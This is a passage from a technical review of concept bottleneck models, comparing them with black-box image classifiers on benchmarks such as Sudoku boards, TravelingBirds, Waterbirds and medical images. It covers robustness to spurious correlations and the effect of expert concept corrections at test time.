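In *Knowledge Matters*, Gulcehre and Bengio (2013) tested whether learning methods could tell if three block shapes in an image were all the same or one was different. Each image had 64 by 64 black or white pixels, and the shapes varied in position, size and rotation. Standard methods of the time, including support vector machines, decision trees and neural networks with unsupervised pretraining, did no better than chance. Gulcehre and Bengio then divided a network into two parts and trained the first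 to identify the shape at each location. The second part learned to give the final answer from that output. The divided network learned the task perfectly from a few tens of thousands of examples.

They attributed the failures to optimisation. The network seemed to get stuck when it had to learn to recognise shapes and compare them at once, and labels for the shapes let it learn the task. Their result predates many of the techniques that have since made deep networks easier to train, so a black box might do better today. It still shows that labelled intermediate steps can help with problems other than a shortage of data.

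Skirzyński and colleagues' Sudoku benchmark is a recent example with much less data. A completed Sudoku board is valid if each of its nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks contains the digits 1 to 9 once each. These 27 conditions are the concepts, and the label is whether the board is valid. The researchers generated 1,000 images of boards, half of them valid, with a mixture of printed and handwritten digits. They used 600 for training, 200 for validation and 200 for testing.

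The researchers let each model decide a board or leave it to a person, and required it to be right on at least 99% of the boards it decided. They used the validation boards to set how confident a model had to be to decide. The table gives the percentage of test boards that each model decided, with standard errors over ten runs. "Legible" images had 50 pixels per cell, and "blurry" ones had 10.

| Model | Legible images | Blurry images |
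|---|---|---|
| Black box | 2.6 ± 0.8 | 4.3 ± 1.3 |
| Bottleneck | 79.8 ± 5.9 | 58.8 ± 3.8 |
| Concept embeddings | 72.5 ± 9.5 | 36.4 ± 8.6 |

On legible images, with a 99% accuracy target, the bottleneck decided about 160 of the 200 test boards and the black box about five. These figures are not accuracies, since a black box could be right about most boards and still decide almost none. The target allows at most two mistakes on 200 validation boards, and none if a model decides fewer than 100, so one confident mistake is enough to raise the cut-off and leave nearly every board to a person. At a target of 95%, the bottleneck decided 94.8% of legible boards, and at 90% it decided 99.4%.

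The bottleneck trained on 16,800 labels, consisting of 27 concept labels and a verdict for each of the 600 boards, while the black box trained on only the 600 verdicts. When a board is invalid, the black box's label does not show which row or column is at fault. The black box must learn from valid and invalid boards alone that there are 27 separate conditions and that breaking any one makes a board invalid. The bottleneck learns to check each condition from direct examples. Its label predictor, a logistic regression, then only has to learn that a valid board meets every condition.

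The concept errors also affected fewer boards than their number suggests. On legible images, the encoder judged each rule correctly 97.5% of the time. If the mistakes were independent, about half of all boards would contain at least one. Only a quarter did, because mistakes tend to occur together, as when one misread digit affects a row, a column and a block. On blurry images, accuracy per rule fell to 92.3%, and 59% of boards had at least one wrong concept, which probably explains why the bottleneck decided fewer of them.

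Some of the gap between the two models comes from their design rather than from the bottleneck or the labels. Both models worked on the output of a separate network that read the digits. The bottleneck's encoder combined the digits by row, column and block, so the knowledge of which cells belong together was built into it. The black box was a conventional image network, which combines neighbouring cells, so it had to learn that a whole column matters. The researchers also trained the encoder for up to 100 passes through the data, but the black box for at most 20. They did not test a multitask model or a black box with the encoder's layout, so it is unknown how much of the 77-point gap is due to the concepts.

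A bottleneck also lets people write in a rule they already know. Skirzyński and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the verdicts in the training set and trained the models on the digits. The black box lost about 20 points of accuracy, and a bottleneck with a learned label predictor lost about five. A bottleneck that used the validity rule as its label predictor lost no accuracy, since it never learned from the faulty verdicts.

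The researchers expect the result to carry over to checking documents, where a form is valid only if it meets many conditions. They also warn that their simplified tasks may overstate the savings on real tasks. In Sudoku, the list of conditions is complete and a program can compute every concept label from the digits. A tax office may know its list of required sections, but someone would have to label each section on hundreds of forms. For most diagnoses, doctors have no complete list of criteria.

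The robot results show how much a bottleneck's performance depends on the form of the labelling rule. A robot's type depends on a weighted tally of its body parts, and no single part decides it. Skirzyński and colleagues trained on 3,800 images and gave one bottleneck every concept in the labelling rule except elbows. It was 84.5% accurate, against 88% for the black box. The bottleneck's label predictor had learned from the true concept values that knees count, but the images were too small for the encoder to tell whether a robot had knees. The black box learned only from the pixels and the labels, so nothing in its training led it to give weight to a feature it could not detect.

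## Changed backgrounds and other spurious correlations

With enough training data, a black box usually catches up with a bottleneck model, but adding data doesn't remove a spurious correlation that is present in all of it. If bottleneck models benefit from good concepts, they should handle a new background better, since the concepts for a gull would describe the bird and not the sea behind it. If the benefit comes from the extra labels, any model trained on those labels should do as well.

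### Birds on new backgrounds

To test this, Koh and colleagues made TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which they cut each bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a picture from Places, a collection of photographs of different kinds of location. For training, they randomly gave each of the 200 species its own kind of place, so that every black-billed cuckoo, for example, appeared on a forest path. For testing, they reshuffled the pairs, and the cuckoos appeared in coffee shops. The background therefore identified the species perfectly in training but matched a wrong species in the test.

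The table compares the errors on these images with the errors on ordinary CUB photographs.

| Model | Species wrong, ordinary photographs (%) | Species wrong, TravelingBirds (%) | Concepts wrong, ordinary photographs (%) | Concepts wrong, TravelingBirds (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 17.5 | 62.7 | – | – |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9 | 48.2 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3 | 49.6 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
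| Independent bottleneck | 24.0 | 48.2 | 3.4 | 7.2 |

The bottleneck models beat the black box by 13 to 14.5 points, far more than the spread between runs. The bottleneck models still got about half the birds wrong, at least twice as many as on ordinary photographs. Some of that increase may come from the cutting and pasting, which makes the pictures look odd whatever the background is.

Koh and colleagues explain the lead by noting that species on many different backgrounds share each concept. Suppose that all crows, and no other species, appear on a forest path, and that 50 of the 200 species, including crows, have black wings. If every species has the same number of photographs, the correlation between "forest path" and "crow" is 1, but the correlation between "forest path" and "black wing" is only about 0.12. A black box can therefore learn to identify a species from its background alone,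 whereas each background is only weakly correlated with wing colour.

This explanation is incomplete, because the majority vote gave every photograph of a species the same 112 concept labels. In training, the background determines the species and the species determines the concepts, so the background determines every concept. An encoder that memorised the backgrounds could get all the concept labels right without using any features of the birds. To predict black wings this way, it would have to recognise 50 unrelated kinds of place, whereas black wings look much alike across species. The birds are therefore easier to learn from, but the labels don't prevent the encoder from using the background instead.

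The encoders got about eight of the 112 concepts wrong per photograph with a changed background, compared with about four per ordinary photograph. This suggests that they used the background to some extent, which may be why the bottlenecks failed on so many birds.

Koh and colleagues left their multitask model out of this test, so it is unclear how much of the bottleneck model's lead came from the extra labels. Learning wing colour might also have made the multitask model's shared layers rely more on the bird, but its species prediction could still have used the background.

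### Birds with one attribute changed

TravelingBirds leaves the birds themselves unaltered, so an encoder could still do well by recognising the species and listing its usual attributes. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach et al., 2025) tests for this with 38,400 synthetic images of birds that each have one attribute from another species, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown.

An image generator asked for a blue jay with a yellow crown tends to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures together, one of the jay with a yellow crown and one of another bird that has a yellow crown. They averaged the two generation processes wherever they were similar, and did this less as the pictures took shape. For each combination of bird and attribute, they made 500 pictures and kept the 50 in which a vision-language model was most confident of the new attribute. People then checked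 samples and discarded unreliable combinations.

They tested bottleneck models trained on CUB on the 17 changed attributes that are also among the usual 112 concepts.

| Model | Concepts correct on ordinary CUB photographs (%) | New attribute detected (%) | Replaced attribute reported as absent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 96.7 | 40.8 | 51.6 |
| Joint bottleneck | 96.9 | 34.3 | 54.0 |
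| Concept embeddings | 81.3 | 45.7 | 87.2 |
| People | 82.5 | 94.0 | 96.8 |

Bottleneck models match the species-wide labels better than people do on ordinary photographs, but people do far better on the changed birds. In one example, a bottleneck model gave the blue jay with the yellow crown exactly the concepts listed for a normal blue jay.

Bader and colleagues point out that every bottleneck detected the new attribute less often than a coin flip would. That comparison is a little harsh because most attributes are absent from most birds, so a cautious model will often predict "absent". A set of models trained separately for each concept almost always did. The independent bottleneck also detected the replaced attribute in 48% of the pictures, which is harder to excuse because the attribute was no longer there.

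An independent bottleneck trained on the crowd workers' labels for each photograph, which vary within a species, still detected the new attribute only 32.8% of the time. CLIP and five similar vision-language models, choosing among all the attributes in a group such as crown colours, picked the right one 39% to 47% of the time. Random guessing would score 9.3%, and people scored 92.4%. Bottleneck models that take their concept scores from vision-language models like these are likely to make the same mistakes.

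SUB measures only concept predictions, so it doesn't show how a bottleneck's species predictions would change. It does change the interpretation of TravelingBirds, where the concept labels probably taught the encoders to rely on the bird more than the background, but not to detect each attribute separately. Such an encoder will handle a familiar bird against a new background but fail on an unfamiliar combination of features.

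### Learning the concepts without the shortcut

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label only through a spurious correlation. In TravelingBirds, the encoder learned its concepts from the same photographs that contained the shortcut. In *Learning Concept Credible Models for Mitigating Shortcuts* (2022), Wang, Jabbour and colleagues used image noise, or graininess, as the shortcut. They made the photographs of some species noisier than others, as might happen with birds that are hard to approach, but trained the concept encoder on photographs in which noise was unrelated to species.

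They tested each model on photographs with the same link between noise and species, then on photographs without the added noise. The table gives the percentage of species each model identified correctly.

| Model | Shortcut present | Shortcut removed |
|---|---|---|
| Black box | 75.7 | 55.8 |
| Bottleneck | 71.6 | 72.8 |
| Image features and concepts together | 76.0 | 69.7 |
| Bottleneck plus a model of its errors | 75.6 | 76.0 |
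| Both paths, with a penalty favouring concepts | 76.0 | 75.2 |

The black box lost 20 points when the shortcut disappeared, and the bottleneck lost nothing. The bottleneck's 17-point lead is somewhat larger than its lead on TravelingBirds, and its accuracy held up much better than it did there. The two shortcuts differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the result is what one would expect if the encoders trained on TravelingBirds had learned to use the background.

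The third row is relevant to the dispute about labels. The model in that row received the predicted concepts but could also use anything else in the image, and it recovered 14 of the 17 points. Most of the gain therefore came from having the concepts available, and restricting the model to them added only about three points.

The last two models are hybrids, and a small example shows how they work. Suppose that the label is the sum of a known concept C and an unknown but real feature U, and that a shortcut S always equals C in training. A linear model can fit the training data perfectly with any weights on C and S that sum to 1. The usual choice, the solution with the smallest weights, puts a half on each, so its predictions are wrong whenever S and C differ. A bottleneck uses only C, so it ignores both S and U.

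One hybrid first fits a bottleneck, which gives C its full weight, and then trains a second model on the bottleneck's errors. In the example, only U is left to explain, so S does not help unless it is correlated with U, in which case the second model may still learn the shortcut. The other hybrid avoids this by fitting both paths together, with a heavier penalty on everything that is not a concept. Wang and colleagues set the penalty as high as they could without making the model significantly less accurate than the black box on data like the training data.

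Both hybrids rely on the assumptions that the shortcut adds no information about the label beyond what the concepts provide, and that it does not affect the concepts. Wang and colleagues broke the second assumption by training the encoder on photographs in which noise was correlated with the species. The hybrids still outperformed the other models except at the strongest setting.

These bird experiments suggest that a bottleneck should beat a black box after a shift if the concepts correlate less with the shortcut than the label does in the encoder's training data, and if the encoder still detects the concepts reliably after the shift. TravelingBirds met these conditions only in part, while Wang and colleagues built an experiment that met them almost perfectly.

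### Chest x-rays and skin lesions

Medical images often contain shortcuts, because sicker patients go to different hospitals or lie down for their x-rays. Yang, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *A Textbook Remedy for Domain Shifts*, designed a bottleneck model called KnoBo for this problem. They built ten datasets, five of chest x-rays and five of skin lesions, each with a yes-or-no label and one planted shortcut. In one dataset, all the training images with a condition come from one sex and all those without it come from the other. The test images reverse the pattern. The other shortcuts include age, race or skin colour, the patient's position and the hospital.

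KnoBo's 150 concepts are questions such as whether an x-ray shows ground-glass opacity, a hazy patch in the lung. The language model GPT-4 wrote them from articles in PubMed, a database of medical research. A separate simple classifier answers each question from the features of a frozen image network. A linear layer then predicts the label from these answers, and a penalty pushes each of its weights towards the sign a language model gave for it.

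The concept classifiers were trained on a lot of extra data. For x-rays, this was 377,110 images with radiologists' reports, which a language model read to label the concepts present. No such collection existed for skin images, so the researchers had GPT-4V, a model that can describe pictures, write captions for 56,590 of them. The other models used frozen networks pretrained on the same images and texts, but most of these models were not trained on the concept labels.

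One rival did, a black box fine-tuned on the same data as the concept classifiers, with an ordinary linear layer on top. Another rival combined KnoBo's concepts with a side channel, and a third was LaBo, the bottleneck model from the few-shot tests. The table gives average accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 50 on the planted-shortcut tests. The "no shortcut" columns come from ten other datasets that the researchers split at random.

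| Model | X-ray, shortcut holds | X-ray, reversed | X-ray, no shortcut | Skin, shortcut holds | Skin, reversed | Skin, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned vision transformer | 96.7 | 17.0 | 70.2 | 95.6 | 47.6 | 84.3 |
| Linear classifier on frozen features | 95.2 | 30.7 | 73.8 | 91.9 | 52.1 | 82.8 |
| Black box trained on the concept data | 86.9 | 55.1 | 67.0 | 88.9 | 59.1 | 77.2 |
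| KnoBo's concepts plus a side channel | 95.2 | 30.6 | 74.7 | 92.2 | 52.0 | 81.7 |
| LaBo | 93.5 | 34.8 | 72.1 | 89.9 | 51.4 | 80.0 |
| KnoBo | 89.7 | 58.8 | 73.1 | 86.0 | 71.9 | 78.1 |

(For reversed skin images, Yang and colleagues' own summary gives KnoBo 70.5, but their five individual results average 71.9.)

KnoBo beat the fine-tuned transformer by 42 points on reversed x-rays and by 24 on reversed skin images. On x-rays, much of this advantage came from the concept data rather than the bottleneck. Compared with the linear classifier, the black box trained on the concept data gained 24 points and KnoBo gained 28. On skin images, that black box gained only seven points and KnoBo gained 20, so the bottleneck seems to matter more there. When there was no shortcut, the same black box was the worst or second-worst model on both kinds of image, so the extra training did not help it in general.

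Adding an unrestricted side channel to KnoBo's concepts removed their benefit, leaving accuracy on the reversed images practically the same as the linear classifier's. Wang and colleagues' first assumption explains why. In these datasets the shortcut predicts the training label perfectly while the concepts do not, so the side channel can use the shortcut to correct every mistake the concepts leave. LaBo did little better, even though it is a true bottleneck. Yang and colleagues attribute this to its concepts, which it selected for each dataset from the confounded training images.

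The averages don't show how much KnoBo's accuracy varied between shortcuts. When the x-ray shortcut was the collection the image came from, KnoBo scored 52.3% after the reversal, about the same as guessing, and the transformer scored 0.1%. When the shortcut was the patient's age, KnoBo scored 38.8%, worse than the black box trained on the concept data, which scored 53.8%. Chest findings change with age, so the concepts themselves probably correlate with that shortcut. With a hospital shortcut in the skin images, KnoBo scored 77.5% and the transformer 10.0%.

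Performance also depended on how well the model detected the concepts. When Yang and colleagues replaced the trained concept classifiers with CLIP's own scores for each phrase, a combined measure of accuracy over all the tests fell from 73.7 to 69.9 for x-rays and from 78.2 to 73.4 for skin images. The source of the concepts mattered much less. Using concepts that GPT-4 wrote without reading any documents gave scores of 72.9 and 77.7, within a point of the scores with concepts from PubMed.

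Which kind of model is better for a clinic depends on how often its patients break the pattern in the training data. If a share p of them do, and each model keeps the accuracy in the table for each kind of patient, the transformer's accuracy on x-rays is 96.7 − 79.7p and KnoBo's is 89.7 − 30.9p. KnoBo is therefore more accurate when p is above about 14% for x-rays, or about 28% for skin images. When the training data has no shortcut, KnoBo beats the transformer by three points on x-rays but loses by six on skin images, 78.1% against 84.3%. Yang and colleagues attribute KnoBo's weaker results on skin images to the lack of a large training set for its concept classifiers.

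### Cats, dogs and their surroundings

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar used MetaShift to check their theorem that concepts perpendicular to a confounder reduce the error it causes. In one test, most dogs in the training photographs were outdoors and most cats were indoors. They kept the training set at 1,700 images and varied how many broke this pattern. Their concept model beat a linear classifier on the same CLIP features, and the margin widened as the imbalance grew. The result also held for other simple classifiers, including decision trees.

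They had checked by hand that the concept list contained nothing about the surroundings. They also measured how much the concepts overlapped with "indoor" and "outdoor" in CLIP's feature space. The overlap was 0.80, about half the typical overlap between concepts. It was small but not zero, so the concepts met the theorem's condition only approximately.

In a second test, one class appeared in a different setting in the test images than in the training images. A model might learn to tell horses from elephants using images of horses in one setting, and then have to recognise horses beside barns. The test used three such pairs of classes, with four training sets for each. The concept model did better in all 12 comparisons, usually by more than 10 points.

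These results are not conclusive, because each test set contained only one of the two classes. A model that called everything a horse would score 100% on horses beside barns. The concept model probably recognised the animals better, since it won on all three pairs, but accuracy on a single class doesn't show whether a model recognises the animal better or just predicts that class more often.

The choice of black box matters even more. *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) tests three kinds of bottleneck model on a shifted version of MetaShift. They scored 83.7%, 84.5% and 90.5%, all higher than the 80.4% of a linear classifier on the same CLIP features. But CLIP scored 94.7% with no training on the task, by matching each picture to the name of a class. It had never seen the misleading training photographs, so it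 had not learned from them to associate dogs with the outdoors. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar compared their concept model only with classifiers trained on the biased photographs, so their results do not show whether it would beat CLIP used this way.

### Concepts that describe the background

In Choi and colleagues' experiments on Waterbirds, the bottlenecks did much worse than the black boxes when the backgrounds changed. Waterbirds resembles TravelingBirds but has only two classes, water birds and land birds, shown on backgrounds of water or land. All three bottlenecks were about 98% accurate or better on data like the training data. After the shift they scored 32.0%, 45.0% and 46.2%, while the linear classifier scored 54.1% and CLIP without further training scored 61.1%. A score below 50% on two classes means the models were mostly relying on the background.

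The lowest score came from a model with a general-purpose list of concepts. Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, examined its concepts and found none that distinguish waterbirds well from landbirds. A concept such as "beach" is itself the shortcut, so a bottleneck gives no protection if the model can base its predictions on that concept.

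Choi and colleagues conclude that concept-based predictions are not inherently more robust. They list three ways in which a shift can break a bottleneck model. Noise or blur may change the concept scores even though the concepts in the picture are the same. The scores may be right, but the label predictor may rely on concepts that no longer go with the label. The concept list may also lack a concept that would predict the label both before and after the shift. On small photographs of ten classes with added noise and blur, the two models with concepts in words scored 81.2% and 82.6%, a little below the linear classifier's 84.1%. That fits the condition, since noise and blur involve no shortcut for the concepts to leave out.

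Their remedy adapts a deployed bottleneck to new, unlabeled images. It moves the concept directions so that the scores resemble those from training, refits the label predictor, and adds a few new concepts. It takes provisional labels from CLIP or the linear classifier, whichever is more confident. On Waterbirds, this raised the three models' accuracy to between 60.7% and 62.7%. That is almost exactly the accuracy of CLIP alone, so the adaptation seems mainly to have made the bottlenecks as accurate as one of the black boxes that supplied their labels.

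Enouen and Galhotra instead asked people to find the bad concepts. They deliberately gave a bottleneck model a list containing both bird parts and surroundings. On Waterbirds, its top concepts for waterbirds included "beach", "harbor" and "lake" alongside "hooked seabird beak". They report a worst-group accuracy of 25.8%, which is the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model handles worst.

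Six computer science students then marked the concepts that seemed irrelevant. Deleting these lowered worst-group accuracy to 13.9%, because the model had relied so heavily on the background that it gave little weight to the bird. Retraining the label predictor without the deleted concepts raised accuracy to 33.2%, but the model now relied on "water" and "bamboo" instead of "beach" and "forest". Deleting concepts one by one does not work while the background still predicts the label in the training data.

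Their method, CBDebug, uses the deleted concepts to change the training data:

1. It scores every training photograph on the concepts that people marked.
2. It trains a classifier to distinguish the real pairs of scores and labels from pairs with the labels shuffled. Photographs that look more like the shuffled pairs get more weight, because they break the correlation.
3. It blends pictures of the unwanted concepts into some of the other photographs, and then retrains the model.

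Of the 4,795 training photographs in Waterbirds, 1,057 show waterbirds on water and only 56 show waterbirds on land. To make the label independent of the background, each of the 56 would need a weight of about 15, and each of the 1,057 a weight of about 0.3. Using one participant's choices, CBDebug assigned average weights of 7.1 and 0.6, respectively. This corrected only part of the imbalance, probably because concept scores indicate the background only roughly.

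Retraining doubled worst-group accuracy to 51.9%, though the result varied by 16 points between sessions. Weighting alone reached 55.6%. When GPT-3.5 marked the concepts in place of the students, the full method reached 58.3%. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender, the full method raised worst-group accuracy from 8.7% to 51.3% but lowered average accuracy from 76.2% to 68.7%.

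Unlike a black box, a model with readable concepts lets people see the word "beach" and object to it. On Waterbirds, however, two students marking the same model agreed on only 51% of their choices about what to object to.

### Black boxes trained for robustness

Most of the black boxes in these comparisons were trained the usual way, by minimising average error, on data that contain a shortcut. The simplest alternative for engineers who suspect a shortcut is group reweighting, which gives each combination of label and background the same total weight. On Waterbirds, the rule "water means waterbird" is right for 95% of the training photographs but only half of the reweighted data, so the network has to learn a better rule. Reweighting requires knowing the background of each photograph, but it needs neither concepts nor a bottleneck.

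None of the studies above compared a bottleneck with a black box trained this way. This is a large gap in the evidence, because Waterbirds and the first MetaShift test contain enough exceptions for reweighting. In their review of earlier work, Yang and colleagues mention that many studies found such methods no better than ordinary training, and that others found it was enough to retrain only a network's last layer. If retraining the last layer is enough, the rest of the black box already contains the features of the bird, and the shortcut comes mainly from how the last layer weighs them.

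Enouen and Galhotra come closest to a direct test. They applied two methods that need no information about the background to PIP-Net, a model that predicts from image patches it has learned to recognise. Just Train Twice gives more weight to the photographs that a first round of training got wrong. Learning from Failure uses a deliberately biased network to find the photographs that break the pattern. PIP-Net's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 71.9% on its own, 71.7% with Just Train Twice and 75.4% with Learning from Failure. It reached 79.4% with CBDebug, which also had the students' marks, so knowing what the shortcut is evidently helps. But PIP-Net is itself a kind of bottleneck, so these figures don't show how a reweighted black box would compare.

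Reweighting cannot help when the training data contain no exceptions to the spurious correlation. In TravelingBirds, every training photograph of a crow shows it in its assigned kind of place, and in Yang and colleagues' confounded datasets, every training patient fits the pattern. A model can then learn to ignore the shortcut only with information from another source. KnoBo used hundreds of thousands of other x-rays and their reports, and Wang and colleagues' encoder used photographs without the misleading noise. In TravelingBirds, the only such information was in the concept labels, which show that species on unrelated backgrounds have the same wings or beaks. With those labels, concept bottleneck models beat the black box by 13 points or more, but still identified no more than about half of the birds.

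## Expert correction at test time

In TravelingBirds, concept labels gave the models information that the photographs lacked, but only during training. A person who corrects a concept at test time adds information about the specific bird or knee being assessed. Training labels alone cannot explain a gain from such corrections, because a multitask model learns from the same labels, but its answer doesn't change when someone corrects its concepts. It is still unclear whether real people correct concepts well enough to help, and whether the same amount of their time could improve a black box just as much.

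### How researchers carry out a correction

For the knee x-rays, Koh and colleagues replaced the encoder's predicted value for a finding with the true value from the dataset and ran the label predictor again. To choose the order of corrections, they corrected each finding on its own in the validation set and ranked the findings by how much the grade predictions improved. They used this order for every test x-ray.

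Correcting the bird models takes an extra step, because the label predictors of the sequential and joint models take raw scores with no upper or lower limit, so no score means "certainly yes". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They also corrected related attributes together, since a person who sees a black wing can answer every question about wing colour. If a part of the bird was hidden in the photograph, they did not use the species' label for it.

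Correcting concepts one after another also requires a way to choose the next one. Koh and colleagues picked groups of bird attributes at random. In *Improving Intervention Efficacy via Concept Realignment in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), Singhi, Kim and colleagues picked the concept whose predicted probability was closest to 0.5, where the model is least certain. Skirzyński and colleagues picked the concepts most likely to change the predicted label.

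In all these experiments, a program supplied the corrections, usually by copying the dataset's own labels. Koh and colleagues call this program an "oracle". Human experts can misread an x-ray or skip a question, and the program does neither, so the results show what corrections could achieve at best.

### Corrections on knees and birds

Correcting two of the ten knee findings cut the error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3, well below the black box's. With all ten corrected, the independent model had the lowest error of the three kinds of bottleneck model, although it had been slightly worse than the others before any correction. Its label predictor was the only one trained on true findings, which are slightly unfamiliar inputs for the other two.

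When all ten findings are correct, the independent model's label predictor receives the true findings. Margeloiu and colleagues measured an error of 0.16 in that case, so correcting two findings achieved about half the error reduction that correcting all ten could.

Corrections can also make a model less accurate. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the knee X-rays with the concept weight λ at 0.01 instead of 1, which put far more weight on predicting the grade than on predicting the findings. Inserting the true findings made this model slightly less accurate. Its scores had diverged from the findings they were named after, so its label predictor had learned to use them in some other way.

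The form of the label predictor also affects how much corrections help. When Koh and colleagues replaced the small three-layer network with a single linear layer, the models were about as accurate as before, but corrections helped them less. The researchers could not explain why. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (De Santis, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2026) provides a likely reason. A label predictor of the wrong form still makes mistakes when every concept is right, and the encoder's errors can hide this weakness before any correction. In one of the paper's tests, a model predicts the horizontal position of a pendulum from a picture, with the angle as a concept. The paper's method searched for a formula and found the true rule, 8 sin(θ) + 10, and the error fell to zero as the corrections became complete.

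In the knee data, zeros stand in for findings that nobody read. Inserting one of these zeros as a correction can reveal that the person's knees never reached grade 2, which a radiologist looking at the x-ray would not know. This gives the oracle an unfair advantage and may account for part of the fall in error.

Corrections also raised accuracy substantially on the bird photographs, though only once they covered several groups of attributes. The independent model again gained most. Singhi and colleagues found that their baseline bottleneck needed an average of 13 corrections per photograph to go from about 68% to 90% accuracy. They trained a small extra network to update the remaining concepts after each correction, so that confirming a white wing also makes a white belly more likely. In some cases, this network cut the number of corrections needed to reach a given accuracy by more than 70%.

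The oracle's advantage is larger on the birds because its corrections are the species-wide labels from the majority vote, so an unusual bird receives the attributes typical of its species. A person would already have to know the species to supply those values. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that their bird results are optimistic because they assume that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same attributes.

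An informal replication shows that the benefit of correction depends heavily on the majority vote. It trained bird models on the crowd workers' labels for individual photographs instead of the majority-vote labels. When every concept was set to its label, the sequential model's accuracy fell from about 40% to 30%, and the joint model's fell from about 70% to 15%. Only the independent model improved, from near zero to between 40% and 50%. Saralajew and colleagues found that the workers' noisy labels identify fewer than half of the birds, so they could hardly have helped a model that was already 70% accurate. But noise doesn't explain why the joint model's accuracy fell so much further than the sequential model's. The joint model had probably stored more information about the species in its concept scores, and the corrections erased it.

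### An expert who is sometimes wrong

The robots benchmark of Skirzyński and colleagues lets researchers control how reliable the corrector is. A person can see a robot's parts but cannot easily tell which of the two types it is. The table gives the accuracy of an ordinary bottleneck model after corrections to at most one concept, at most three, or all of them, for comparison with the black box's 88%.

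| Concept list | Corrector | No corrections | Up to one | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the labelling rule | Always right | 84.5 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 92.0 |
| From the labelling rule | Right 80% of the time | 84.5 | 88.6 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
| From the labelling rule | Language model | 84.5 | 83.9 | 83.5 | 83.6 |
| Some foot types missing | Always right | 77.6 | 83.5 | 84.5 | 85.7 |
| Some foot types missing | Right 80% of the time | 77.6 | 81.8 | 81.8 | 80.5 |
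| Some foot types missing, labelled by CLIP | Always right | 71.9 | 60.8 | 57.3 | 53.6 |

With the concepts from the labelling rule and a perfect corrector, the bottleneck beat the black box by four points. A single correction produced nearly all of this gain. The concept that most often needed correcting was whether a robot has knees, which the encoder can only guess.

With a corrector who is right 80% of the time, the first correction raised accuracy to 88.6%, about the same as the black box, and further corrections lowered it to 86.0%. This would be expected if the encoder was already better than the corrector on most concepts. Such a corrector improves on a guess about the knees, but raises the error rate from 5% to 20% on a concept that the encoder gets right 95% of the time.

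People should therefore correct a concept only where they are more reliable than the encoder. *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that learns when to leave a concept to an expert who may be inaccurate. Such a model needs to learn how reliable the expert is on each concept, because an average can mislead. Skirzyński and colleagues also had a language model correct the concepts from the images. Like the simulated expert, it was right about 80% of the time overall, but on the knees it did no better than chance. The simulated expert's corrections gave the bottleneck 42% of the gain from perfect corrections, while the language model's gave it 11%. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the gains swapped as well.

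Building expert knowledge into a model the wrong way can also remove the benefit of corrections. Some developers force a concept's weight to have the sign that experts expect. Skirzyński and colleagues did this on a knee task with a plausible but wrong sign, and the constraint set the weight to zero. Accuracy before corrections rose because the model no longer relied on a concept it could not detect. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight without the constraint. A developer who checked only the accuracy before corrections would have preferred the constrained model.

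Correction cannot supply a concept that is missing from the list. In one version of the benchmark, the list contained six specific foot types in place of the general foot shape, as if annotators had listed only what they saw in the training images. The test images included four more types, which appeared on 40% of the robots. For those robots, every foot concept is false, and the bottleneck cannot represent whether the feet are pointed or flat. With all concepts corrected, the bottleneck model classified 77% of those robots and 92% of the others correctly. Its overall accuracy was 85.7%, about two points below the black box's.

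A side channel did not solve this problem. The vectors in concept embedding models did contain the missing foot shape, since a separate classifier trained on the vectors of robots with new foot types could recover it 99% of the time. But a classifier trained on the familiar foot types was right only 30% to 90% of the time on the new ones. The label predictor had not learned to use the information in this form. No design that Skirzyński and colleagues tested beat the black box with this list, even with perfect corrections.

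### Why a true value can make the answer worse

When CLIP rather than people labelled the concepts, perfect corrections lowered the bottleneck's accuracy from 71.9% to 53.6%, little better than random guessing. They also lowered accuracy by almost nine points with concepts written by a language model and by almost six with single words ranked by CLIP.

Leakage explains how this can happen. In the earlier example with four types of input, the concept is absent in both C and D, but their scores of 0.3 and 0.1 let a label predictor tell them apart by answering 0 when the score is below 0.2. Suppose a person sees that the concept is absent in an input of type C and sets its score to 0. The person is right, and the model had already judged the concept absent. But the score is now below 0.2, so the label predictor's answer changes from 1, which was correct, to 0, which is wrong.

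Replacing the models' scores with their own yes-or-no answers, as in the earlier leakage test, lowered accuracy by a similar amount. Skirzyński and colleagues saw the same drop on two real datasets. When the concepts came from the labelling rule, their true values helped more than the models' own answers, so in that case the corrections added real information.

Fully correcting the CLIP-labelled concepts did not improve the accuracy of concept embedding models, which scored 84.8% both before and after. The procedure corrected concepts for only about 5% of robots.

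Automatic labels save the cost of annotation, but in this benchmark they also removed the ability to benefit from a person's corrections.

### Corrections on shifted inputs

Corrections should be most valuable when the input is unusual, because then the encoder makes the most mistakes. A radiologist can often read a noisy scan that a network gets wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested whether corrections work on such inputs by adding black and white specks to test images and then correcting the concepts in random order.

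Once every concept was corrected, a plain bottleneck model was as accurate on noisy images as on clean ones. The two accuracies must match because full correction replaces every score with a fixed value, so the label predictor receives nothing from the image. Concept embedding models were more accurate than plain bottlenecks on clean images, especially when concepts were missing. But even with every concept corrected, they remained much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones.

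After an expert corrects a concept, the vectors still carry other information about the image. Noise distorts this information into something the label predictor never saw in training, which makes the prediction worse however many concepts are correct. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. They describe a trade-off in which a side channel makes up for missing concepts on familiar inputs but interferes with corrections on unfamiliar ones.

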